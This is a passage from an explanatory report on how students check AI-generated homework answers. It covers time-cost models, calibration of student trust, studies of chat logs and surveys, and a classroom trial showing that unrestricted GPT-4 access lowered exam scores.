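The student therefore has to test the answer against the printed problem, not the tool's equation. If the tool's solution ends with its own check, the student should see whether that check uses the problem's wording or only the equation. Checking against the worksheet is also safer than checking against the tool's copy of the question, because the tool may have misread the photograph. None of this requires algebra, so a student who could not have written the equation can still catch the error.

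### When checking takes as much skill as solving

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, calls checks like these bounded, meaning they confirm an answer with little effort and without reconstructing the work. Osano calls other checks unbounded, such as deciding whether a proof is valid or whether a model suits a situation, and argues that they take nearly as much skill as doing the work, and sometimes more, because a plausible error can be harder to catch than to avoid.

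Suppose the task is to prove that if n² is even, then n is even. The tool writes, "Let n = 2k. Then n² = 4k², which is even." Each line is correct, and the statement is true, so testing numbers will never produce a counterexample. But the argument shows that even numbers have even squares, which is the converse of the statement in the task. A valid proof could start from an odd number, n = 2k + 1, and show that its square, 4k² + 4k + 1, is odd. To spot the error, a student has to distinguish a statement from its converse, and a student who can do that reliably can probably write the proof. Osano cites 2003 research by Selden and Selden in which undergraduates often judged proofs poorly and relied on features such as layout and symbols.

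Modelling problems raise a similar difficulty. A pond has 100 fish, and a year later it has 150. How many will it have ten years after the first count? If the population keeps growing by half each year, the answer is about 5,770. If the pond can support only 1,000 fish and growth slows as the number nears that limit, the answer is about 920. Both models reproduce the 100 and the 150, so the student can't use substitution to choose between them. The student has to do the hard part of the problem, which is judging whether food and space limit the fish, and at what number.

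A student who can't follow the working can still partly check an answer by testing special cases. Many of Suárez and González's trainee physics teachers struggled with the integrals in the charged-rod problem, but the problem also included two extreme cases that can be understood without integration. Far from the rod, the field should match that of a point charge, kQ/d², where Q is the charge, d the distance and k a constant. For a rod of length L, the correct formula for the part of the field pointing directly away from the rod is kQ/(d√(d² + L²)). This passes the test because L hardly matters when d is large, so the formula gives roughly kQ/d².

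The wrong formula kQ/(d² + L²) also passes the test far from the rod. It fails only close to a very long rod, where halving the distance should double the field but barely changes the formula's result. A trainee who knew how the field behaves in both cases could have rejected the formula without doing an integral. Another formula that passed both tests could still be wrong at distances in between.

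*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some evidence that checking is easier than solving. Three AI models checked their own solutions to very hard maths problems step by step, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving. This is a weak test, however, because a model that got 60% of its steps right could score 60% as a checker by approving every step. The models were also strong enough to solve much of the material, so the result is weak evidence about a student who could not.

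### When asking and checking saves time

Let H be the number of minutes a student needs to solve a problem alone, A the minutes spent asking (photographing or typing the question and waiting), and V the minutes spent checking. Let r be the share of answers that the student rejects and then works out alone. The average time with the tool is

A + V + rH

so the tool saves time when A + V is less than (1 − r)H. The costs in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) have the same structure, with a worker who redoes the task after finding an error. The table uses invented but plausible times, and assumes that the tool is wrong 5% of the time and that the student catches every error without rejecting any right answers.

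| Task | Solving alone | Asking | Checking | Redoing, on average | Total with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line equation | 0.5 min | 1 min | 0.25 min | 0.03 min | 1.3 min |
| Two numbers from their sum and product | 5 min | 1 min | 0.5 min | 0.25 min | 1.75 min |
| A proof that takes almost as long to check as to write | 30 min | 1 min | 28 min | 1.5 min | 30.5 min |

The tool saves time on the problem in the middle row. The one-line equation is too short to be worth photographing, and the proof takes too long to check.

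Students also lose time when they reject right answers. At the rates in the survey of engineering students described earlier, a student using a tool that is wrong 5% of the time would reject about 25% of its answers, most of them right. For a problem that takes 10 minutes to solve and 6 to check, rejecting those right answers raises the average total from 7.5 minutes to 9.5, which removes most of the time the tool saves.

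A more accurate tool reduces only the time spent redoing work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows that if the student still checks, even a perfect tool can't make the work more than H ÷ (A + V) times as fast. For the two numbers, that limit is 5 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3. Lijo applies the same reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but once an expert reviewed each output and redid the failures, GPT-5, a 2025 model, made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast.

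How long should a student go on checking? Lijo treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to find something new. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Suppose a found error takes R minutes to repair and a missed one costs c minutes later, perhaps because the student learns a wrong method and has to unlearn it before a test. Checking is then worthwhile only if the tool's error rate, q, is above a threshold:

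q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q ÷ q†). With κ = 2, R = 10 and c = 60, the threshold is 4%. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, the best checking time is about 3.2 minutes per answer, and the student misses errors in 4% of answers. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the best checking time falls to 1.8 minutes, but the student still misses errors in 4% of answers. In this model, a better tool saves time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only when the tool's error rate drops below the threshold.

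Overestimating the tool lowers accuracy. A student who believes the error rate is 5% when it is 20% will check each answer for less than half a minute. This saves about 4 minutes per answer, including repairs, but leaves an undetected error in 16% of answers. Counting the later effects of those errors, the student loses about 3.2 minutes per answer overall. The student can't see this loss while checking, so the habit feels efficient. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 4%, the student would have to check 74 answers to similar problems and find them all correct.

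These figures assume at most one error per answer and a student who weighs the costs sensibly. Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written business briefs, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer checked more when Lijo gave it a higher error rate, but it switched between checking almost everything and almost nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change. When Lijo gave it an error rate a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

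A school can also reduce each student's checking time by having a tutor check the material before anyone uses it, as *Verified, not generated* (2026) recommends for large introductory courses.

### What the time calculation leaves out

The formula treats any reduction in solving time as a benefit, but teachers set homework largely so that students will spend time solving problems. A tool can therefore save time and still defeat the purpose of the assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they built.

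The formula also treats H and V as fixed, although both should fall with practice. A student who needs 10 minutes for an age problem today may need 4 after solving several, and will also get faster at spotting a faulty equation. If the student gives every problem to the tool instead, solving one by hand may still take 10 minutes, so the tool will seem to save as much time at the end of the term as at the beginning.

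Osano proposes two rules. Students should build up the skills for a type of problem before they delegate it to an AI, and they should delegate only what they can check. By the second rule, a student who can test a pair of numbers but can't judge a proof may safely delegate the algebra but not the proof. Osano argues for these rules from research on learning, not from a trial of them. Osano leaves open whether students must first do the work by hand or whether that is only how schools have taught mathematics so far.

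The checks also differ in how much practice they give the student. Testing 27 and 34 takes a few seconds and teaches little about quadratic equations. Solving the problem again takes the most time but gives the student nearly all the practice the teacher intended.

### What one class's chat records show

*What the submission does not show* (Kontorovich and Wallach, 2026) is a study of 23 first-year students in a linear algebra course at a teacher education college in Israel. Three homework assignments each included a problem to solve with a chatbot of the student's choice, usually ChatGPT. Students submitted their solutions along with screenshots of the whole conversation. There were 59 conversations, containing 429 mathematical prompts.

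| What the prompt asked for or did | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a term, method or step | 186 | 43% |
| Judge the student's own idea | 118 | 28% |
| Solve the problem | 111 | 26% |
| Continue the student's partial solution | 10 | 2% |
| Dispute the AI's mathematics | 4 | 1% |

Students asked the chatbot to check their ideas about 30 times as often as they told it that its own mathematics was wrong. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (2026) describes surveys, with about 350 responses, in which physics students also reported "checking correctness" of their own solutions as one of their most frequent uses of AI. Students who use AI this way are directly affected when it misses errors or invents them, as described earlier.

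Most of the linear algebra students' submissions stayed close to the chatbot's output. In 14 of the 59 cases they submitted it unchanged, and in 39 they made only minor revisions, such as rephrasing it or fixing formulas that the right-to-left Hebrew layout had scrambled. Two students changed the mathematics substantially, and in four cases the student abandoned the AI's answer.

At least some of the other 53 submissions involved thinking. In 30 conversations, students mainly asked for explanations or tested their own ideas, and 27 of those also ended in a submission close to the AI's output. One student asked what two terms meant and proposed a conjecture before taking the chatbot's solution, but the homework showed none of this. The 17 conversations in which students mainly asked for a solution look more like simple copying, and nine of them ended in an unchanged answer. Only one of the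 16 conversations in which students asked the chatbot to check a substantial share of their own ideas ended that way. Testing ideas may not have caused the difference, because students who understood more may have been more likely both to test ideas and to rewrite the answer.

Students who departed from the AI's answer did not always improve on it. One assignment asked whether every square matrix (a square grid of numbers) is the sum of a symmetric matrix, which mirrors itself across the diagonal, and an upper triangular one, which has only zeros below the diagonal. A chatbot wrongly told one student that a general square matrix could not be written this way. The matrix with rows (1, 5) and (2, 3), for example, is the sum of a symmetric matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3) and an upper triangular one with rows (0, 3) and (0, 0), and the same construction works for any size. The student rightly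 abandoned the answer and tried to prove the opposite.

Another student objected to a chatbot's reply that a decomposition was possible for every square matrix. All three decompositions in the assignment are possible, so the student was apparently disputing a correct reply. A third student received the same correct conclusion from a chatbot, based on a faulty construction, and submitted a disproof.

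The four disputes don't give a detection rate, because Kontorovich and Wallach do not report how many of the chatbots' replies were wrong. Students had doubts at least four times, but some may have expressed other doubts by asking for clarification. The records would not show a student opening a textbook or testing an answer on paper. All the students were training to be maths teachers and knew that their lecturer would read the conversations, so other students might check less.

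### What students say they do

Surveys are more reassuring, but they rely on what students report. For *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), Nizamani, Lee and colleagues surveyed 211 students on a computing course at Virginia Tech after each of seven assignments in autumn 2025. On each assignment, 93% to 100% of those who had used AI reported at least one kind of check. The kind varied with the work. On an algorithms assignment, 87.8% of AI users said they had run tests, compared with 27.5% on a report about a design's usability, where there was little to run. Between 71% and 82% reported "manual reasoning" on every assignment, which could mean anything from working through the logic to a quick read. The course also taught students to assess AI output, so its figures may be higher than those elsewhere. By contrast, Kontorovich and Wallach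 cite a 2025 survey in which half of the prospective teachers did not check AI-generated solutions.

Students may check AI answers less when they work in a group. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) followed 96 students on a data analytics course through three individual assignments and three stages of a team project. It reports that test-running among AI users fell from 59.5% on individual work to 20.5% in teams. The direction is believable, but the two percentages do not seem comparable. So large a fall would have produced a much bigger test statistic than the published one, and elsewhere the paper mixes shares of students with shares of all the checks they named. When counted consistently, with non-users included, tests fell from 33.2% to 13.8% of responses. The first team stage also involved no coding, which explains some of the drop. Students may have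 assumed that a teammate would do the testing, though the survey did not cover this.

Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues asked Boston University students to describe in their own words how they checked AI answers (*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, 2026). Of the 105 students in the study, 100 answered at the start of the spring 2026 semester and 99 at the end. The table shows the percentage of respondents who described each habit, and a student could mention more than one.

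| Reported habit | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem again to check the AI | 25 | 30 |
| Reading through the AI's steps | 34 | 26 |
| Comparing with course materials | 13 | 16 |
| Searching online | 8 | 14 |
| Checking little, or only when something looked wrong | 5 | 12 |

Changes of this size could easily be due to chance in a group of 100. The share of students who had never used AI for the course also fell from 33% to 6%, so more students had a habit to describe by the end. Three language models sorted the answers into categories and a fourth settled disagreements, but no person coded a sample for comparison. The results do not clearly show that checking increased as much as use did.

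One section of the course also had nine classroom demonstrations of AI, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes. In one, the instructor gave a chatbot problems from the course and compared its answers with the known solutions. In another, the AI drew an incorrect diagram of the forces in a lab experiment. Of the 60 students who attended at least one demonstration and answered the final survey, 25 said the sessions had changed how they used AI at least somewhat, and 21 said not at all. The study can't show whether demonstrations improve checking, because it does not report checking habits separately for this section, which also had a different instructor and different class times from the others.

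Students who say they check AI answers may still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, 91.6% of university students endorsed verification, but they reported less growth in their ability to judge accuracy. In *Making the Invisible Visible* (2026), software engineering students who kept journals of their AI use were more confident, on average, about the exchanges in which they recorded a check. That confidence is justified only if the check could have exposed an error. A student who put B = 20 back into Ann and Ben's faulty equation would also have recorded a check and felt more confident, even though that check could not show that the equation was wrong.

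Students may also describe their habits too favourably. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. Exaggerating how carefully they check answers is a smaller untruth than denying AI use, and students can probably convince themselves of it more easily.

Researchers can record what students do instead of asking them about it. *RelianceScope* (2026) logged students' chatbot messages, their code edits (including pasted text) and the time they spent on each stage of a programming task. Such a log can show whether a student changed the code after pasting it in. For maths homework, researchers would also need the student's rough paper, where a check like 26 × 35 would appear, and a record of which AI answers were wrong.

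## Measuring whether students' trust matches a tool's accuracy

Students don't have time to check every AI answer, and which ones they check depends partly on how accurate they think the tool is. A school might try to measure this belief with one survey question, such as "How much do you trust ChatGPT with your maths homework, from 1 to 5?" A student who answers 4 may expect four answers in five to be right, or may simply like the tool. The school also can't tell from the 4 whether the student copies the tool's answers (reliance), or whether their trust is too high for the tool's accuracy on this homework (calibration). It would need to measure trust, reliance and calibration separately.

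### Trust and reliance

Students' trust is easiest to compare with a tool's accuracy when they predict its score, for example how many of 20 equations of a given type it would solve correctly. A student who says 19 when the tool gets 16 right has overestimated it by 15 percentage points. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to rate their confidence in a statistical forecasting model from 1 to 5. In some experiments, participants also estimated how often the model's forecasts would come within a set distance of the truth. Only these estimates can be checked directly against the model's accuracy.

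Reliance is a behaviour, so researchers have to observe it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) describes a study design that records the student's own answer, whether the tool's answer was correct, and whether the student then followed the tool's answer. The table shows invented results for one student on 40 problems.

| Student's first answer | Tool's answer | Problems | Student ended with the tool's answer |
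|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 4 | 2 |

The student ended with the tool's answer on 36 of the 40 problems, so counting only agreement would give a reliance rate of 90%. But on 20 of those problems the student already had the same answer. When the answers differed, the student switched to the tool's answer in 11 of the 12 cases where the tool was right, and in 3 of the 4 where the student was right. The student finished with 32 right answers, up from 24, which is the same number they would have got by copying the tool every time.

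This design probably understates how much students rely on these tools at home. Many students photograph a problem before trying it, and having to answer first makes them think about it more.

Researchers often use reliance as a stand-in for trust. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they typically test whether trust is appropriate by varying how trustworthy the tool is and measuring how much people rely on it. The results can mislead when something other than trust affects reliance. For example, a student with an essay due at midnight may copy more answers than usual without trusting the tool more.

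### A calibration table

A researcher can test a student's calibration by showing them a mix of right and wrong AI answers. The student judges whether each answer is right and says how sure they are of that judgement, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Here are invented results for 100 judgements.

| Confidence band | Average confidence | Judgements | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
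|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 55% | 10 | 6 | 60% | −5 points |
| 60–69% | 65% | 10 | 7 | 70% | −5 points |
| 70–79% | 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% | +5 points |
| 80–89% | 85% | 20 | 15 | 75% | +10 points |
| 90–100% | 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | +20 points |

On average the student was 82% confident but right only 72% of the time, so they were overconfident by 10 points. Most of this overconfidence is in the top confidence band, where they were nearly certain but still wrong a quarter of the time. They are also unlikely to look at those answers again.

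*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of AI models that mark students' work, uses two measures that turn such a table into a single number. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each band by its number of judgements:

0.10 × 5 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.40 × 20 = 12 points

This is larger than the 10-point overall gap because underconfidence in the lower bands no longer cancels out some of the overconfidence above.

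The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. An incorrect judgement made with 95% confidence contributes 0.90 before averaging, while a correct one contributes 0.0025. Assuming the student's confidence in each judgement equalled the average for its band, their score is 0.22. They would have scored 0.20 by saying "72%" every time, so varying their confidence made their score worse.

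Each confidence band needs many judgements. If the judgements are independent, the Wilson interval for the top band runs from about 60% to 86% correct, so the overconfidence in that band is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for the lowest band runs from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to support a conclusion. The engineering survey described earlier could not have produced this table, because its three-point confidence scale doesn't translate into percentages.

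A student can be well calibrated and still miss every error. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a student who accepts every answer with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Calibration studies should therefore also report how often students accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

A class average can also be misleading. Suppose half the students are 95% sure, the other half are 55% sure, and everyone is right 75% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, although no student is well calibrated. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) gives a reason to expect such differences between students. It cites a 2024 study by Prather and colleagues in which stronger or better-calibrated beginners could ignore an AI tool's poor suggestions, while the same tool could lead struggling students further off course.

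The researcher also needs an answer key. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students rated 962 AI outputs. They called 82.2% perfect, said 17.3% had minor flaws, and reported major errors in five (0.5%). They were less confident in their ratings when they saw minor flaws than when an output looked perfect. These figures are the students' own ratings, so they don't show how often the tool was wrong. The 0.5% could mean that the tool rarely made serious mistakes or that the students rarely noticed them.

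### What students believe about AI and how they use it

General surveys of attitudes seldom measure trust in a tool's accuracy. *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Adair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) reports several surveys by the College Board, which runs the SAT. In May 2025, 85% of about 600 students agreed that students can benefit from using AI to enhance their learning. In a survey of about 1,000 students in October 2024, 60% were concerned about AI spreading wrong information and 52% about relying on it too much. Two-thirds agreed that using AI too much would make them dependent and less intelligent. Half neither agreed nor disagreed that its benefits outweigh its risks.

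These answers don't conflict, since a student can expect AI to help them learn and still worry about it. They are also weak evidence about homework, because the question about concerns did not mention schoolwork. A student who ticked "wrong information" may have been thinking of fake news and still trust AI's algebra solutions.

In a second College Board report, *Variation in High School Student, Parent, and Teacher Attitudes* (Adair, Congiusta and colleagues, 2025), 85% of students with mostly As and Bs agreed that AI can enhance learning, compared with 79% of those with mostly Cs or lower. The smallest group in that comparison had 125 students. If that was the low-grade group, its figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance could explain the difference. Even a real difference would not show which students judged the tools more accurately.

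In *Skepticism vs. Convenience*, O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues (2026) asked 52 physics students at Virginia Tech, most of them in their first year, to rate their agreement with two statements on a seven-point scale before a lesson about language models. The first was that getting help on a problem from a language model can leave them with false confidence in their understanding, and the second was the same claim about help from an instructor or teaching assistant. 67% of the students agreed more strongly with the statement about AI, 17% rated the two equally, and 15% agreed more strongly with the one about instructors.

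The 52 students were wary of AI's effect on their understanding, but most thought it was accurate. Among them, 79% agreed that language models can solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy, and 54% agreed that the models can accurately check a student's work. Half used the models at least weekly to get solutions, and 53% used them for this more often than they thought was best for learning. Most said convenience (71%) and deadlines (65%) would be likely reasons for using one. A survey question about "trust in AI" would have mixed the students' confidence in AI's answers with their doubts about learning from it.

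The lesson included a demonstration of false confidence. Students used a chatbot to learn how to solve a problem about the Doppler effect, the change in a sound's pitch when its source or the listener moves. The listener in this problem moved towards a stationary source, and nearly everyone got the right answers. More than half then rated their understanding of Doppler problems at 7 or more out of 10. Next, the students had to solve a problem with a moving source, using their notes but no AI, and more than half got it wrong.

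The formula for the pitch a listener hears depends on whether the listener or the source is moving. Let f be the pitch of the source, v the speed of sound, and u the speed of approach. The listener hears f(v + u)/v when the listener moves and fv/(v − u) when the source moves. For a 500 Hz siren, a speed of sound of 340 metres per second and an approach speed of 34 metres per second, these give 550 Hz and about 556 Hz. A student who used the first formula for a moving source would get a plausible answer, correctly higher than 500 Hz, and would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

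The students misjudged how far their understanding extended. Checking the chatbot's answer would not reveal this calibration problem, because the answer was right. The evidence is informal, though. O'Brien and colleagues give no exact counts, and the majority who were confident could overlap with the majority who were wrong by as little as one student. The figures alone therefore don't show that most of the confident students were wrong, although the instructors did observe that many students with wrong answers seemed confident. The activity also had no comparison group that learned from a person or a textbook, so it can't show that AI caused more false confidence than other kinds of help.

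After the lesson, 88% of survey respondents agreed that AI help can give false confidence, up from 58% before it. The share who agreed that language models solve problems better than the average physics student fell from 54% to 32%, although the instructors had not played down the models' abilities. One student wrote that they trusted AI much less after learning that language models are "probability machines". Lower trust is more accurate only if students trusted the models too much before, and the study did not compare their opinions with any model's results. Fewer students answered the second survey, and both surveys were anonymous, so some of the change may reflect who took part.

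Some students may rely on AI even when they doubt its answers. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight graduate computer science students as the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students said they relied heavily on AI despite having little trust in it, and relied little on human experts, whom they trusted highly. They avoided teaching assistants and instructors partly because they feared judgement or embarrassment, while AI was private and always available. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option when they were stuck at 2 a.m.

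The study had eight participants, so this finding is only suggestive. The researchers also inferred reliance from students' descriptions of their habits, not from logs of whom they asked for help, and they report no numerical scores for trust or reliance. If the pattern is common, warning students that AI makes mistakes may do little to reduce their use of it, because they already believe it does.

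### How students react when a tutor makes a mistake

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) examined how 27 introductory computer science students responded to two text-based tutors. They told the students that one tutor was human and the other was AI, but the same researcher wrote both tutors' replies. In sessions of about 30 minutes, the students explained in plain English what short pieces of Python code did.

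In interviews afterwards, students described ten incidents, split evenly between the "human" and "AI" tutors, in which a tutor rejected a correct answer, misunderstood or wrongly answered a question, or set a problem that was too easy. Noticing a mistake lowered a student's opinion of the tutor, but students usually explained it away or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. One student excused the "AI" tutor because "AI doesn't remember a lot", and another excused the "human" tutor with "We humans make mistakes." Vu and colleagues found no consistent difference between reactions to the two tutors.

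Ten incidents are too few to rule out a difference. The researchers did not check whether students believed the labels, and several said that the "human" tutor behaved like an AI. The study also did not measure reliance, because students could not drop one tutor and continue with the other. It shows how students described the mistakes they noticed, mostly soon after a friendly session, but not whether they would have checked the tutor's next answer more carefully.

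### Complacency and algorithm aversion

Older research on automation describes two ways trust can fail to match accuracy. People may stop checking an aid that usually works, which researchers call complacency, or they may abandon a good aid after seeing it make a mistake, which Dietvorst and colleagues call algorithm aversion.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people working with automated systems. They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. They also describe errors of omission, such as a student would make by leaving a mistake uncorrected because an AI checker failed to flag it, and errors of commission, such as a student would make by copying a wrong AI answer. Training and instructions did not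 prevent these errors in the studies they reviewed.

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants predicted either how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes. Participants saw the model's results, a person's results, both, or neither before choosing whose forecasts would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in all five experiments. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the business students and 90% to 97% larger for the states.

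Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, this clearly held even for those who had seen the model outperform the person. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its results and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing a person's errors clearly reduced confidence in the person in only one of the four experiments. Participants who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the person, yet most bet on the person, so measuring confidence alone would have missed their preference.

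The student evidence fits complacency better than aversion. The medical student described earlier stopped checking after a run of right answers, and the learners in the statistics lesson reported few of the chatbot's errors. Complacency appears under competing demands, which homework often involves. The students in Vu and colleagues' study noticed mistakes but mostly forgave them, and the children who believed that the Scratch tutor was always right were not averse to it.

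The conditions that produced algorithm aversion are also less common in homework. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true result after every practice forecast, whereas a student may not learn that an answer was wrong until the teacher returns the work, if at all. Participants who rejected the model did no extra work, because they had to make their own forecasts either way, but a student who gives up a homework helper has to solve the problems. The model was also visibly off on most forecasts, missing a business student's position by about 23 places out of 100 on average, while a good maths tool is exactly right most of the time.

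Aversion may still affect some students. Surveys of AI users leave out anyone who tried a chatbot, saw it make a mistake and stopped using it. Vu and colleagues warn that students could become less willing to rely on an AI tutor after seeing errors over a longer period. The engineering students' false rejections are weak evidence of aversion, because their task was to look for errors.

The same student might also have both reactions, checking less during a long run of right answers and then giving up the tool after losing marks because of it. A study could look for both by recording a class's AI answers for a term, marking them all, and noting when students learned of an error. Complacency would show up as less checking during runs of right answers, and aversion as less use after a known error. None of the studies here followed students in this way.

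### When students check a better tool less

Complacency can cancel part of the benefit of a more accurate tool. In an invented example, a tool's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, but the share of errors that students catch also falls, from 60% to 10%. The share of answers with unnoticed errors then falls by less than half, from 8% to 4.5%, even though the tool's error rate fell by three quarters.

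| | Older tool | Better tool, less checking | Better tool, same checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 5 | 30 |
| Errors missed | 80 | 45 | 20 |
| Undetected error rate | 8% | 4.5% | 2% |

The error rate falls by three-quarters, but the undetected error rate falls by less than half. Students' trust could still be accurate for both tools if they believed that the first was right 80% of the time and the second 95%. A survey of trust alone would therefore not show that students catch a smaller share of the second tool's errors.

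A smaller improvement in accuracy could even leave students with more undetected errors. If the error rate fell only to 10% and students caught 10% of the errors, they would miss errors in 9% of answers, up from 8% with the older tool. But any tool that is wrong less than 8% of the time would leave fewer undetected errors than the older one, even if students stopped checking, because they can't miss more errors than the tool makes.

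## Separating the harm of wrong answers from the harm of copied ones

A student who does homework with AI may score lower on a later test because they learned something false from the tool, or because they copied its answers and missed the practice. A more accurate tool would mislead fewer students, but it might also make copying more attractive. Several large studies have found lower scores among students with access to AI. None of them varied how often the tool was wrong, so the evidence about the effect of errors is indirect.

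### Four things a student can do with an answer

Suppose the homework is the rectangle problem from earlier, whose answer is 20 cm, and a test a week later has a similar question. In the test question, the length is 3 cm more than twice the width and the perimeter is 36 cm, so the width is 5 cm and the length is 13 cm.

A student who copied "20 cm" without reading the working got no practice writing the equation, and should do about as well on the test as if they had skipped the homework. A student who studied the correct solution may learn as much as they would have by solving the problem alone, or more if they would have got stuck.

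The effect of accepting a wrong answer depends on whether the student reads the working. A student who copies only the answer, 21⅓ cm, loses a homework mark but learns no less than a classmate who copied the correct answer, 20 cm. A student who studies the incorrect step that turns 2(3w + 4) into 6w + 4 may repeat the mistake in the test, write 6w + 3 = 36, and get the wrong answer, 14 cm. A student who catches the mistake may learn from correcting it, or may give up on the problem and miss the practice.

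| Case | Likely effect on a later test without AI | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer copied | Lower score than after solving the problem | A tool that always gives correct answers, against no AI |
| Right answer studied | Similar or higher score | Correct answers that students must explain, against the same answers with no such task |
| Wrong answer accepted | Same as copying a right answer if the student ignored the working, lower if they learned a false method | The same tool with and without planted errors |
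| Wrong answer caught | Higher score if the student works out the correction, otherwise little change | The same errors with and without a warning beside each one |

Researchers can't simply compare students who copy with students who study, because the two groups probably differed before they used AI. They can randomly assign what the tool does. Let N be the average test score of students with no AI, C the score of students whose tool always gives correct answers, and E the score of students whose tool makes errors. Then

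N − E = (N − C) + (C − E)

The total loss on the left is the loss from having answers available, N − C, plus the loss from their being wrong, C − E. A trial needs all three groups to separate the two losses.

### The trial in a Turkish high school

The best-known trial measured N and E but not C. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran it with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

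Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem had a very similar practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, which gave them a reason to get the practice answers right by any means available.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control classes had their notes and textbook. The "GPT Base" classes also had a chat window running GPT-4, instructed to help the student solve the problem. The "GPT Tutor" classes used the same model with longer instructions to give hints in small steps and never the full solution. These instructions also included the teachers' correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

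| Average score out of 100 | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI for the GPT classes | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The GPT figures are the control averages plus the estimated effects. Practice scores rose by 48% with GPT Base and 127% with GPT Tutor. Exam scores fell by 5.4 points (17%) with GPT Base, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 10 points. The preregistered comparison, which did not adjust for students' earlier grades, gave a smaller loss of 3.5 points. GPT Tutor's exam result was close to the control group's, but its interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so the tutor may have slightly lowered or slightly raised exam scores.

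Students with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial can't show what students remembered a week later.

To measure GPT Base's error rate, the researchers sent it a typical student message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time. It used a wrong method (a "logical error") in 42% of its answers and made a calculation slip in 8%. The error rate varied widely from problem to problem.

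### What the chatbot's errors did to exam scores

A tool that is wrong half the time could easily have taught students false methods. Bastani and colleagues looked for this by testing whether GPT Base did more harm on exam problems whose matching practice problem it tended to get wrong. In their model, the effect of having GPT Base on a given problem is

a + b × (logical error rate) + c × (arithmetic error rate)

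The table gives the estimates in points out of 100. The last row applies the average error rates of 42% and 8%.

| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| a: effect if GPT Base were never wrong | +36.2 | −3.5 |
| b: change if it always made a logical error | −44.8 | −2.9 |
| c: change if it always made an arithmetic error | −49.2 | −9.9 |
| Effect at the average error rates | +13.4 | −5.5 |

Errors had a large effect on practice scores. Without them, GPT Base would have raised scores by about 36 points, as much as GPT Tutor did. On the exam, errors account for about 2.0 of the 5.5 points lost (0.42 × 2.9 + 0.08 × 9.9), or a little over a third.

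If the estimates for the two kinds of error are independent, the interval for that 2.0-point loss runs from a loss of 5.4 points, nearly the whole effect, to a gain of 1.4 points. The 3.5 points that remain when the chatbot is never wrong are not clearly different from zero either.

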